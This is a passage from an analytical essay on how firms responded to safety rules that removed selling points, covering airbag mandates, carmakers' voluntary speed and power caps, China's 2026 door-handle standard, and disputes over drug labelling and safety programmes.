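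Dole's rule also meant that a carmaker leaving out the airbag could no longer simply add nothing. It had to install automatic belts instead, which cost money and annoyed many customers. Albaum attributes the airbag's eventual success over automatic belts to customers' belief that airbags were safer. Because the rule was a performance standard that allowed either device, a company with airbags could still advertise them as better than what its rivals offered.

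Chrysler did this most conspicuously. Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about airbags in 1971, now ran the company, and in 1988 it began to make driver's airbags standard on some models. Making them standard also solved the problem GM had in the 1970s, because buyers no longer had to ask for an airbag and dealers couldn't talk them out of it. Abeles and colleagues concluded that Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler gained "halo effects", in which their early use of airbags helped their marketing as a whole.

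News of survivors was easier for people to understand than crash-test data. In 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers survived, a story that received wide coverage. The insurer Allstate had bought newspaper advertisements in 1974 about a couple who survived a serious crash in a Buick with airbags. But very few cars on the road had airbags then, so such stories were rare and few readers could easily buy a car with one.

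Insurers also reduced the effective price of airbags by offering discounts on premiums, because they paid for many crash injuries. Allstate offered 30% off premiums for medical payments and personal injury as early as 1973, and Nationwide later did the same. The discounts had little effect while hardly any cars had airbags, but became more useful once buyers could choose between similar models with and without them.

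In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger in cars, beginning with the 1998 model year. Unlike Dole's rule, the law specified the technology. By then several companies were already advertising airbags, and Albaum found that the industry's opposition faded once driver's airbags proved popular with buyers.

Carmakers fought the airbag requirement when airbags earned them nothing and largely stopped when airbags began to attract customers, which is nearly the reverse of what the argument about lost selling points predicts. They may have stopped because so many companies had adopted airbags by 1991 that a mandate no longer took much of an advantage from any of them. Their earlier resistance is easier to explain by cost and by fear of lawsuits over airbags that failed or caused injuries.

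### Did Mercedes-Benz and Volvo oppose a mandate?

The pricing models predict that the companies with the safest products will oppose a minimum standard, even if they already meet it. Mercedes-Benz and Volvo are the obvious test cases because both had a reputation for safety.

Neither Mercedes-Benz nor Volvo supported the passive-restraint rule at NHTSA's public meeting in May 1975. Mercedes-Benz said the three-point seat belt was the most important protection and that an airbag should supplement it. It was already working on a system that combined the two. Volvo said it could comply by the 1979 or 1980 model year. It had tested airbags that met the standard at the required 30 miles per hour, and sometimes at 40. But it preferred a federal law requiring people to wear belts, and wanted airbags to remain optional.

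Their position matches the prediction, but their reasons are weak evidence for it. Neither company yet sold airbags to the American public, so neither had an airbag premium to protect. Both had invested heavily in belts. Volvo had installed shoulder belts since 1959 and had studied 28,000 Swedish crashes to show that they worked. That work earned little credit under a rule designed for people who refused to wear belts.

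Volvo's earlier behaviour also fits the prediction poorly. In October 1973 it petitioned NHTSA to issue a rule, complaining that the delay might force it to discard work it had already done. In 1974 it was the only carmaker to accept that airbags seemed cost-effective, given how few Americans wore belts. A company trying to keep airbags as its selling point would have had little reason to help the regulator's case. Volvo may have wanted a decision so it could plan its cars.

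Volkswagen might be a stronger candidate, because it was already selling cars with automatic belts and a passive-restraint mandate would have forced its competitors to offer something similar. It had asked NHTSA in 1973 to accept those belts under the rule, but in 1975 it said it preferred belt-use laws to a mandate. Still, it had sold only about 30,000 cars with the belts by mid-1976, and nothing in its testimony suggests that it feared losing an advantage.

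Mercedes-Benz had an airbag advantage by the mid-1980s, but Dole's rule posed little threat to it because rivals could comply with cheap automatic belts. The airbag's history therefore isn't a clean test of whether a safety leader will fight a rule that brings its competitors up to its level.

### Would the market have provided airbags anyway?

The economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston argued in 1995 that the market would have provided airbags without a mandate. In their view, buyers became willing to pay for airbags as they learned from other people's experience that airbags worked, and carmakers responded. They argued that the earlier resistance reflected a lack of demand rather than a market failure.

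Good evidence supports part of this argument. Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler installed airbags when cheaper automatic belts would have satisfied the rule, and many cars had driver's airbags before the 1991 law took effect. Airbags also spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe, which Albaum attributes to customer demand.

But Albaum's history also suggests that the rule kept airbag development going long enough for that demand to develop. In 1975, with no firm requirement in sight, the main potential suppliers had stopped production work on airbags, and most had suspended research spending. One of them, Allied Chemical, said it didn't expect meaningful production without a federal mandate, because carmakers wouldn't place large orders. After GM stopped selling airbags, buyers had little chance to learn from experience with them. Even the foreign demand depended partly on the American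 rule, because that demand grew out of favourable experience in the United States.

Albaum admits that he was not a neutral observer. He had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags and a board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported the study. But the suppliers' withdrawal is a matter of public record and doesn't depend on his judgement.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different periods. Mannering and Winston make a strong case that the 1991 law was unnecessary for driver's airbags, which were already spreading. But the rules of 1970 to 1984 did matter, as Albaum argues persuasively. Without them, airbags would probably have survived in expensive cars such as Mercedes-Benz models, and might have reached ordinary cars years later. It is hard to know how many years, because the technology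 would also have become cheaper in the meantime.

### Where the carmakers were right

Some of the industry's objections were well founded, especially its warnings about children. At a public meeting in 1969, GM described a test in which an inflating airbag threw a dummy of a six-year-old backward with lethal force. Ford found in tests that year that a bag could kill a standing child whose face was close to it. Researchers working for GM then tested airbags on baboons in place of small children and showed that the bags could cause serious injury or death.

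GM's engineers reported in 1972 that they had reduced the danger with porous fabric and bags that inflated more gradually. Supporters of the rule came to regard the problem as minor. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found that only 123, or under 3%, were sitting or standing where an airbag would hit them early in its inflation. But a related survey by the institute found that only 7% of children were properly restrained, so hard braking could have thrown many others into that area.

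Passenger airbags became common in the 1990s, and some of them killed children in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. The institute later attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to inflating front airbags. Most of the victims were passengers, and more than nine in ten of those were children or infants. Many were not wearing belts or were in rear-facing child seats directly in front of the airbag.

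The rule contributed to the danger. NHTSA wanted to protect people who didn't wear seat belts, so its test required the car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles per hour. Stopping a body that heavy takes a forceful airbag, which is more dangerous to a small child sitting close to it. In 1997 NHTSA changed its requirements so that carmakers could use less powerful airbags. Carmakers also joined insurers and safety groups in urging parents to put children in the back seat.

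The companies were also right that airbags worked best with belts. NHTSA at first hoped that airbags would replace belts, but later conceded that people needed at least a lap belt in rollovers and side crashes. The agency's early estimates of airbags' benefits were also too high. In 1973 a panel of GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone could have saved 18% of the people killed, compared with 31% for lap and shoulder belts. Safety advocates criticised the study as biased against airbags, but NHTSA's later evaluations found that a driver's airbag reduced the risk of death by only a little over 10%.

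The carmakers' economic forecasts were much less accurate. Abeles and colleagues found that the industry tended to overestimate the future cost of airbags, sometimes deliberately, by assuming that it would make few of them. Government agencies and safety advocates often underestimated the cost. When airbags became standard, carmakers passed most of the cost on to buyers, and the effect on total car sales was negligible.

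## When the selling point is itself the hazard

A year after Ford gave up advertising safety, the American carmakers jointly agreed to stop advertising speed. Vehicle makers have agreed to restrain themselves at least four times, usually because they feared that a law would cost them more. These agreements are surprising, because a cap on speed should provoke strong resistance. Many buyers want speed for its own sake, just as some users want a chatbot that will write sexual content.

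### Detroit's resolution of 1957

American carmakers raced because racing sold cars. Ford's racing chief, Jacque Passino, said that nobody at a football game wants to buy a football, but the people at a car race are "all your potential customers" (*Someone Up There Said 'Let's Race,' and Lo Ford Came Flying*, Sports Illustrated, 1967).

By the time the 1956 models appeared, speed had also attracted political attention. The American Automobile Association had urged manufacturers to tone down horsepower, and Time reported that state legislators were seriously discussing requiring a speed governor on every car. A crash at the Le Mans race in June 1955 had killed about 80 people, mostly spectators. In February 1957 Harlow Curtice, the president of GM, proposed that the Automobile Manufacturers Association play down performance. He hoped to avoid federal limits, according to Rotella's *GM's Infamous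 Racing Ban of 1963*, an enthusiast's history that draws on newspaper reports of the time.

The association unanimously adopted a resolution on 6 June 1957. Sports Illustrated's *Events & Discoveries* (1957) reported that members would play down speed and horsepower in their advertising and promote safety features and "useful power" at highway speeds instead. They would also end all involvement in racing, including supplying the pace car for the Indianapolis 500. Every major American maker took part, though the resolution did not bind foreign ones. Fear of regulation was one motive, but Time reported that the companies were also tired of an expensive race.

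The resolution did not limit the cars, and horsepower kept rising into the early 1960s, as EBSCO notes. Companies also went on racing in secret. A Ford official later recalled that they had worked out of "seemingly abandoned warehouses on the outskirts of town". In April 1961 Ford bought the spark plug maker Autolite, which had a $2 million racing programme. Henry Ford II argued that the resolution did not cover a supplier, and two months later he became president of the association that had passed it.

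By the summer of 1962, GM's Pontiacs and Chevrolets were winning races everywhere. Ford withdrew from the resolution in June, complaining that few companies observed it, and Chrysler followed at once. GM officially stayed in. In January 1963 the head of American Motors, which had kept to the resolution, warned that rivals' speed advertising would draw the government's attention. Within days GM shut down its racing programmes, so it obeyed the resolution most strictly after its main competitors had left. One possible reason is that GM sold more vehicles than all other American carmakers combined and was already under antitrust investigation, so it had more to fear from the government than its competitors did.

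### Limits on speed and power in Germany and Japan

The German agreement limited the speed of the cars themselves. According to Just Auto, BMW began it in 1987 by electronically limiting its new V12 saloon to 250 km/h (155 mph), which defused an attempt to impose a speed limit on the autobahn. Mercedes-Benz, Audi and others adopted the same limit, but Porsche did not.

This agreement was informal, so the record is thin, and later accounts disagree about its origin. Autocar India's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter* and Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* both start their accounts in the 1970s, but Jalopnik attributes the pressure at that time to Germany's Green Party, which did not exist until 1980. The 1987 date is more convincing, at least for the electronic limiter.

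The carmakers gave up top speeds above 250 km/h, which few customers ever used, to avoid a general speed limit that would have made every fast German car less appealing. In 2021 Audi's head of technical development called the unrestricted autobahn a unique selling point "made in Germany" (Fortune, 2021). A year earlier, BMW was willing to accept speed limits only on high-risk sections of road (Fortune, 2020).

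In the mid-2000s carmakers quietly began to abandon the limit. Audi, BMW and Lexus wanted to match faster models from Porsche and from Mercedes-Benz, which had itself started selling cars tuned for higher speeds. European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* explains that these faster cars sold in small numbers but at high margins. The limiter had never been hard to remove. A tuner could do it by reprogramming the engine's computer, as The Truth About Cars' *German Speed Limits* (2006) pointed out.

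Japan's carmakers limited engine power instead. From 1989, the members of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association agreed not to sell any car in Japan with more than 280 PS (about 276 brake horsepower). New cars also had a 180 km/h speed limiter. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* describes the agreement as an attempt to prevent a horsepower war when more than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japanese roads. Whether the carmakers feared a particular law is less clear than in the other cases.

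Some cars complied only on paper. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* puts the real output of Nissan's Skyline GT-R at around 320 horsepower, and Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* reports test results of 330 to 340 for the R34 version. Both are enthusiast sites, and owners may have modified some of the tested cars, so the size of the excess is uncertain. Understating power was an attractive way to cheat because the maker kept the performance buyers wanted, and nobody could disprove the official figure without testing a car.

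The agreement did not bind foreign makers, which sold increasingly powerful cars. In July 2004 the association's chairman, Itaru Koeda, called for an end to the limit and said the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because faster crashes kill more people. It would be more plausible if he meant engine power in cars that could not exceed 180 km/h anyway. In October Honda (2004) introduced the Legend with a 300-horsepower engine.

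### The motorcycle makers' limit

The best contemporary record of the motorcycle agreement is *Speed Bleed* (Edwards, 2000), an article in the magazine *Cycle World*. In 1999 Suzuki launched the Hayabusa, which exceeded 190 mph when the previous fastest production motorcycle had reached 176. A promotional video used the carmakers' voluntary limit of 250 km/h to advertise a Suzuki motorcycle. It showed two fast cars on the autobahn at that limit, and then the Suzuki passing between them about 50 km/h faster.

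European legislators disliked the video. The National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa* mentions rumours of new laws and import bans. In October 1999 BMW officials travelled to Japan, warned Japanese makers that lawmakers might ban the fastest motorcycles, and proposed a voluntary cap of 300 km/h. At a meeting in Bologna in December, European and Japanese manufacturers agreed to "freeze and reduce" top speeds and to stop marketing motorcycles on speed. By 2001 no standard motorcycle was to exceed 299 km/h, and the makers promised to consider a further reduction.

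Kawasaki had the most to lose because it was about to launch the ZX-12R as the world's fastest motorcycle, with an expected top speed of 197 mph (317 km/h). It cancelled the press launch and reprogrammed the engine computers, and the bike arrived about 10 mph slower. BMW gave up almost nothing, since its most powerful motorcycle had only about 100 horsepower. BMW's proposal may have been a sincere attempt to avoid a ban, but it also removed an advantage that only its rivals had.

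The motorcycle limit seems never to have ended formally. The large makers have mostly kept their road bikes to about 299 km/h, but in 2007 the small Italian firm MV Agusta released a model named after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h.

### Why firms hold back and why they stop

Suppose two firms each decide whether to hold back or sell a faster product. The table gives invented profits, with the first firm's profit before the second's.

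| | Second firm holds back | Second firm sells more speed |
|---|---|---|
| First firm holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| First firm sells more speed | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both firms earn more if they both hold back than if they both race, because racing costs money and neither ends up ahead. But each firm earns 2 more by selling speed, whatever the other does. If they choose only once and nothing else is at stake, neither has a reason to keep a promise to hold back.

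A credible threat of law can keep both firms to the cap. Suppose that a breach by either firm leads to a law that costs each of them 3. A firm that breaks the cap alone then earns 5, less than the 6 it earns when both keep the cap, so it holds back. But if the firms think the law has only an even chance of passing, its expected cost is 1.5, and breaking the cap is profitable again.

The threat of a law also stops working once one firm has broken the cap, because the law is then coming anyway. The other firm gains 1 if it breaks the cap too and loses 1 if it keeps to it. This may explain why such agreements can last for years and then collapse quickly, as when Chrysler followed Ford out of the 1957 resolution.

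Firms can also punish each other without any law, because they compete year after year. A firm that breaks the cap gains 2 in the first year, then loses 2 every year if its rival retaliates from the second year on. Cheating is profitable only if the firm values next year's profit at less than half as much as this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to about 71%, so more patient firms will cheat too.

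Agreements are therefore more stable when firms can easily measure each other's compliance. Any magazine can test a motorcycle's top speed, and a maker that wants credit for a record has to announce it. Engine power is harder to check, and secret support for a racing team is harder still. The agreements on power and on racing had the most evidence of cheating. The Japanese power agreement still lasted 15 years, perhaps because understating the power of a few famous cars did less damage than openly advertising 320 horsepower.

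It also helps if firms have other ways to compete. A motorcycle maker can still offer better acceleration or handling, and most buyers of a large Mercedes-Benz are probably paying for comfort. Ford was in a weaker position in the early 1960s. Its managers thought its cars were dull and wanted to use racing to attract younger buyers.

Firms that haven't agreed to a cap weaken it, because they can still sell what the members have given up. Porsche and the foreign competitors of Japanese carmakers were in that position. The pressure on a cap is greatest when the capped feature earns high margins, even if it accounts for few sales.

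### The objection that these agreements are cartels

Competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing not to outdo one another, as carmakers would be doing if they agreed to make less comfortable seats. In 1957 Sports Illustrated called the carmakers' resolution "collusion", and one executive told the magazine that the association had reworded the text repeatedly because "they didn't want anyone shouting collusion". According to Rotella's summary, the members agreed to play down performance "independently", a word that would have helped their lawyers defend against that charge.

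Speed, unlike seat comfort, endangers other people. The buyer of a 317 km/h motorcycle accepts a risk that the driver in the next lane never agreed to. An agreement that protects that driver could be worth some loss of competition. It would be much easier to defend than an agreement to stay silent about safety, which leaves buyers less informed.

But this defence depends on how much safety the agreement provides, and the speed limits probably provided very little. A car at 250 km/h is going about twice as fast as most European motorways allow, and a motorcycle at 299 km/h is going faster still. The makers chose limits that would affect hardly any journeys, hoping to avoid laws that would have affected many. The objection is therefore largely right about these cases. It is weaker against caps in general, because a government can impose one without letting competitors decide how much competition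 to give up.

### China's rule on door handles

China has imposed such a cap by law. Tesla popularised electric door handles that sit flush with the car's body. Chinese makers copied them because they looked modern and reduced air resistance, according to Huang's *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (2026). By early 2026, about 60% of the 100 best-selling new-energy models in China had hidden handles (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* describes handle-less doors and automatic pop-out handles as former "core selling points".

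Electrically powered door handles may not work if a crash cuts the power. Chinese regulators began drafting a rule on them after a crash in March 2025 killed three people, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). On 13 October 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit another vehicle in Chengdu at 167 km/h and caught fire. A short circuit had disabled the outside handles and trapped the driver, according to the forensic report obtained by Caixin Global for *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door-Handle Safety* (2026). Police suspected the driver was drunk, but drunkenness would not explain why bystanders could not open the doors.

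Gasgoo also cites official data showing that accidents caused by faulty door handles rose 47% in 2024 and that hidden handles accounted for 82% of them. The size of the risk is hard to judge from these percentages without the number of accidents or the share of all cars that have hidden handles.

The government approved a mandatory standard, GB 48001-2026, on 28 January 2026. Every door except the tailgate must have mechanical releases inside and outside that work without power or tools. The outside handle must withstand 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram object, and leave room for a hand. The inside release must be easy to see and carry a permanent label. Newly approved models must meet most requirements from 1 January 2027 and all of them from 2028, while models already on sale have until 2029, according to Internet Info Agency.

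This standard still allowed flush handles that also worked mechanically. On 10 October 2026 the industry ministry proposed rules that would ban fully hidden handles. AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban foldable screens and require physical controls for lights and wipers. Makers of models already approved would have to file information on innovative designs by July 2027. If they failed to do so and the cars had safety hazards, they would have to stop production and recall the cars. The ministry took comments until 10 November.

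The companies' public response was mostly cooperative. Geely jointly led the drafting of the January standard and supplied test cars and data, according to Huanqiu's *《汽车车门把手安全技术要求》新国标发布 吉利联合主导起草* (2026). In 2025, Geely opened six patents on door-handle safety to the rest of the industry. BYD and Volkswagen's Chinese business also took part. Xiaomi planned a compliant SU7 for late 2026. Tesla's design chief said in September 2025 that the company was working to combine its electronic and manual releases, which would make them more intuitive in "a panic situation", according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Is Redesigning Door Handles That Drew Safety Scrutiny* (2025).

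In August 2026 Tesla and eight other carmakers recalled about 4.2 million cars in China, nearly 3 million of them Teslas. They offered warning labels, more visible covers for the inside door releases, and software that lowers the windows after a crash. These remedies make escape easier but leave the hidden door handles in place.

The lack of open resistance fits the payoff table. Hidden handles were so common that they no longer distinguished one maker from most others, and a law ensures that no rival can win customers by keeping the handles. The deaths had also made the feature harder to advertise. But companies in China have good reason not to criticise a ministry openly, so their public silence is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States. More than 40 carmakers, suppliers and testing institutions helped draft the standard, and any of them could have argued privately for easier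 terms or later dates.

Carmakers may also keep part of the hidden-handle look. The October draft would still allow partly recessed handles if they work mechanically and leave a gap of about 6 by 2 centimetres for the hand, according to Potter's *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles*.

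## Medicines: names, shared warnings and safety programmes

A motorcycle maker that gives up top speed can still sell better handling, but a drug company has far fewer ways to compete once its patent expires, because a generic copy contains the same active ingredient and usually costs far less. The company can still profit from a familiar brand name, a label with fewer warnings than its rivals' or control over how patients get the drug. American drug rules have threatened each of these advantages.

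### The generic name beside the brand name

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the drug laws. One provision required labels and other printed material to show a drug's generic name prominently, in type at least half as large as the brand name. It was aimed more at price than at safety. In *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner*, Justice Harlan (1967) explained that Congress wanted doctors and patients to know that many familiar brands were identical to much cheaper drugs.

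The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required the generic name to accompany the brand name every time it appeared, on labels and in advertisements. A leaflet that mentioned Meticorten twenty times would have had to mention prednisone twenty times too. Thirty-seven manufacturers sued, together with a trade association whose members made more than 90% of the country's prescription drugs. They argued that the law did not give the FDA the power to require this.

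The companies stood to lose prescriptions. Most states at the time barred pharmacists from replacing a brand with a generic, so the name the doctor wrote usually determined which product was sold. A doctor who kept seeing "prednisone" next to "Meticorten" might start writing "prednisone" instead.

In court, the companies stressed that complying would mean changing all their labels and advertisements, destroying printed stock and buying new type, and that refusing would risk criminal penalties. These costs were real, but the companies' emphasis on them is weak evidence of their motives, because they had to show hardship for a court to review the rule before the FDA enforced it. Most of the expense would also have come only once, whereas the effect on prescribing could have lasted for years.

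A trial court sided with the companies, but an appeals court reversed that decision because it thought they had sued too early. The Supreme Court held that companies could challenge such a rule before the FDA enforced it, and sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the rule was lawful. The decision made it easier for every regulated industry to fight a rule without first breaking it.

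The present rule keeps the half-size requirement but drops the "every time" requirement. The generic name must appear wherever the brand name is featured, such as in a headline. If a page uses the brand name only in running text, the generic name has to appear there just once.

This case supports the first two premises of the argument about selling points unusually well. The brand name earned money, and the rule would have made rival products look alike to the people choosing between them. The companies had one good argument for keeping brands distinct, which was that tablets with the same generic name were not necessarily equally good. In the late 1960s, researchers found that some generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol produced lower levels of the drug in the blood than the original brand.

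### One warning for all anti-inflammatory painkillers

A class warning appears on every drug of a given type, usually because the drugs work in a similar way. It can remove the advantage of a company whose label had fewer warnings than its rivals'. In 2005 the FDA decided to put one on anti-inflammatory painkillers, which include ibuprofen and naproxen.

The older drugs in this group can cause dangerous bleeding in the stomach and gut. They block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining. Around 1999, companies began selling drugs that mainly block COX-2 and promoted them as easier on the stomach. Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib), and Pfizer came to sell both Celebrex (celecoxib) and Bextra (valdecoxib). In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx because a long trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

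*Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, by two FDA officials (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), reviewed the evidence on the whole group. The table shows the main long trials. A result of 2 means patients on the first drug had twice the rate of serious heart problems and strokes.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVe | Rofecoxib and placebo | About 2 |
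| APC | Celecoxib and placebo | 2.5 at the lower dose, 3.4 at the higher |
| PreSAP | Celecoxib and placebo | 1.1 |
| VIGOR | High-dose rofecoxib and naproxen | About 2 |
| CLASS | Celecoxib and two older drugs, diclofenac and ibuprofen | No difference |
| EDGE | Etoricoxib (a newer drug) and diclofenac | 1.07 |
| TARGET | Lumiracoxib (a newer drug) and naproxen | 1.44, possibly due to chance |
| TARGET | Lumiracoxib and ibuprofen | 0.79, possibly due to chance |

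The newer drugs looked more dangerous than a placebo but no worse than diclofenac or ibuprofen, which suggested that at least some of the older drugs also harmed the heart. Naproxen looked safer in VIGOR and TARGET, but early results from another trial, ADAPT, suggested the opposite. The figures were also noisy. Patients in both halves of TARGET took the same dose of lumiracoxib, but the rate of heart problems and strokes was almost twice as high in one half as in the other.

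Jenkins and Seligman concluded that they could not rank the drugs by risk. They recommended that every prescription drug in the group carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about both heart risk and bleeding. Celebrex's label also had to describe the drug's own bad trial results. Aspirin was exempt because long trials had shown that it protects some patients' hearts. Any other drug would need similarly strong evidence to be exempt. Pfizer suspended sales of Bextra, which could also cause fatal skin reactions and had no proven advantage over the alternatives.

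The companies had mixed interests. Merck had the most to gain from a finding that all the drugs shared the heart risk. In February 2005 its head of research suggested that such a finding might allow Vioxx to return, but it never did. For Pfizer, the bleeding warning weakened Celebrex's main selling point, although celecoxib had not reduced serious bleeding in its largest trial. But the class warning also covered cheap rivals such as ibuprofen. If it had not, doctors might have assumed that switching to an older drug would avoid the heart risk, as the FDA also feared. The burden on rivals therefore made up for at least part of Pfizer's loss.

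Naproxen had the strongest claim to be safer, but it was off patent and several companies made it, so none had much reason to pay for a large trial that would also help its competitors. Fear of lawsuits also gave companies a reason to accept a warning, since a company is harder to sue for hiding a risk if it has warned doctors about it. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx.

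Celebrex's worldwide sales fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005, then recovered to about $2 billion in 2006. The class warning probably caused only a small part of the fall, because the APC results had already come out in December 2004 and Pfizer had stopped advertising Celebrex to consumers that month. Two days before the FDA announced its decision, Pfizer told analysts that sales of its COX-2 drugs were stabilising, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's COX-2 Safety Plan*, a trade newsletter report.

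A uniform warning can mislead people if the drugs differ in risk. A doctor who sees the same box on every label may think the choice doesn't matter and give a patient with heart disease a riskier drug. Later evidence strengthened this objection. FDA's *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk* (2014) examined a large meta-analysis in which high doses of the newer drugs and of diclofenac raised the rate of major heart problems and strokes by more than a third, while naproxen did not measurably raise it. Most of the FDA's outside advisers still thought the evidence was too weak to say that naproxen was safer.

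Pfizer sponsored a $100 million trial called PRECISION to compare Celebrex with ibuprofen and naproxen. The Center for Public Integrity reported that critics called the trial unethical because it put patients at risk to answer a question that doctors could largely have answered already if the FDA's 2005 decision had not confused them. The results, published in 2016, did not support the critics' confidence, since moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than the other two drugs. However, more than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

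The FDA's choice was reasonable in 2005. Separate labels would have misled doctors too, because many older drugs lacked warnings only because no one had run long trials of them. The FDA also let companies add results for their own drugs below the standard text, so doctors can still see a proven difference, but this favours drugs whose makers can afford a trial.

### Clozapine and its blood tests

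Clozapine can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can also destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required a blood test before a patient received each week's supply. The Swiss company Sandoz, which sold the drug as Clozaril, made patients buy the tests and the drug together. Caremark drew the blood and delivered the tablets, and a Roche laboratory analysed the samples. The package cost $172 a week, or about $9,000 a year, whatever the dose. A senator complained that this was more than five times what Sandoz charged in Europe.

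Sandoz strongly supported the blood tests but resisted letting anyone else carry them out. According to Pink Sheet, a Sandoz vice-president told a House subcommittee in June 1990 that the company had rejected proposals from the Department of Veterans Affairs and others because it would remain liable if someone else's system failed. An FDA official replied that the agency had never required a single provider.

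In July the FDA told Sandoz to remove the name of its testing system from Clozaril's label. According to Pink Sheet, the new text would allow any distribution system that ensured a weekly test before the next supply. The old label had made the requirement look like a uniform design rule that only Sandoz's system could satisfy, and the change made clear that the requirement was a performance standard.

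Sandoz agreed in December 1990 to open up the testing, and 22 states filed an antitrust suit the next day. Pink Sheet reported that the states quoted internal documents in which the company put the cost of the drug itself at only $500 per patient per year and set a goal of keeping half the system's revenue. Sandoz said it made no profit from the system. By then the drug had reached only 7,000 of an estimated 200,000 patients whom other treatments had failed. The tests were useful, though. Sandoz said 173 patients had stopped treatment because of serious side effects and none had died.

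Cost and liability explain some of Sandoz's conduct. Caremark had to hire 300 people and open more than 30 offices, so it would want a long contract. According to Pink Sheet, Caremark's contract ran for 15 years and that of Roche's laboratory for 10. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, alleged that the contracts also barred Caremark and the laboratory from serving patients who took any other company's clozapine. Such a ban could hardly protect Sandoz from lawsuits over its own drug, but it could make the testing requirement harder for generic makers to meet after Sandoz's exclusive rights ended in 1994.

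Sandoz and Caremark settled with the states in 1992 for $20 million, and Sandoz denied all liability. According to Citeline's *Sandoz and Caremark Settle Clozaril Antitrust Case With $20 Mil. Fund*, buyers would get back $38 of each $172 they had paid. About 28,000 people were taking Clozaril by June 1992, four times as many as in late 1990, although the number would probably have grown anyway because the drug was so new. Sandoz also promised the Federal Trade Commission to stop tying the drug to other services.

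The clozapine case shows that a company might favour a strict safety requirement if it controls the only practical way to comply, because the requirement then keeps rivals out. Sandoz had reason to resist only when others wanted to meet the requirement in their own way. The maker of OxyContin later sought the same advantage over rivals with tablets that were harder to crush.

Generic makers later set up their own patient registries, and by 2015 there were six. The FDA (2015) replaced them with one shared programme to reduce the work and confusion for doctors and pharmacies. Pink Sheet's *FDA Working To Smooth Snags In Shared Clozapine REMS* reported early problems with the merger, including website failures, trouble moving the data and repeated extensions of the deadline for doctors to register.

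The FDA (2025) ended the programme in June 2025. It found in its review that doctors now understood the risk much better than in 1989. Patients and carers had also testified that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacies no longer have to check the results before dispensing clozapine.

### Withheld samples and a patented safety programme

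Since 2007 the FDA has had the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme for a drug with serious risks. The strictest programmes limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. They can also obstruct generic makers, which need samples of the brand-name drug to show that their copies work the same way. If distribution is restricted, generic makers can't buy those samples from an ordinary wholesaler.

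*Forces influencing generic drug development in the United States* explains that some brand companies refused to sell samples, arguing that a sale outside the approved channels would break the safety rules. According to a 2017 U.S. Senate bill, a senior FDA official had testified that companies also cited distribution limits they had adopted themselves. A company can't easily blame the regulator for a restriction it chose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* includes an estimate that restricted distribution cost the United States $5.4 billion a year, but the generic industry's trade association sponsored the underlying study.

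The companies' safety argument had some merit. Thalidomide, which returned to the American market in 1998 under tight controls, can harm a fetus after very little exposure. *Don't sell out safety* (2016) argued that critics of restricted distribution relied on inaccurate information and that weakening it would put patients at unjustified risk. But the danger is a reason to require generic makers to handle samples carefully, which the FDA can check, rather than to let a future competitor decide whether they get any.

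The 2007 law also required brand and generic makers to use a single shared programme unless the FDA granted a waiver. A brand company therefore had to negotiate with firms that were about to undercut its price, and each month of delay could mean another month without competition. Liability explains resistance to a shared programme better than cost does, since several companies could split the cost. Patients harmed by a failure of the system might sue the brand company even if a generic maker had caused the failure.

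Patents gave Jazz Pharmaceuticals another way to keep its safety programme to itself. The company's narcolepsy drug, Xyrem, is a form of GHB, a sedative that people misuse and that criminals have used to drug victims. Under the programme, a single central pharmacy and database handled every prescription, which made it easier to spot someone getting prescriptions from several doctors. Jazz held patents on this way of distributing a drug, so a generic maker could copy an unpatented ingredient and still face a lawsuit over the safety system.

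In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed that claims in the patents were too obvious to patent, partly because the FDA had published material describing the distribution plan for a public meeting in 2001. The FDA had approved a generic version in 2017 and allowed it to use a separate safety programme. But no generic reached patients until 2023, under a settlement with Jazz, which also held other patents on Xyrem. Of these disputes, the one over Xyrem's distribution patents most clearly concerned a commercial advantage, because owning a patent on a safety system doesn't make the system cheaper to run or less likely to fail.

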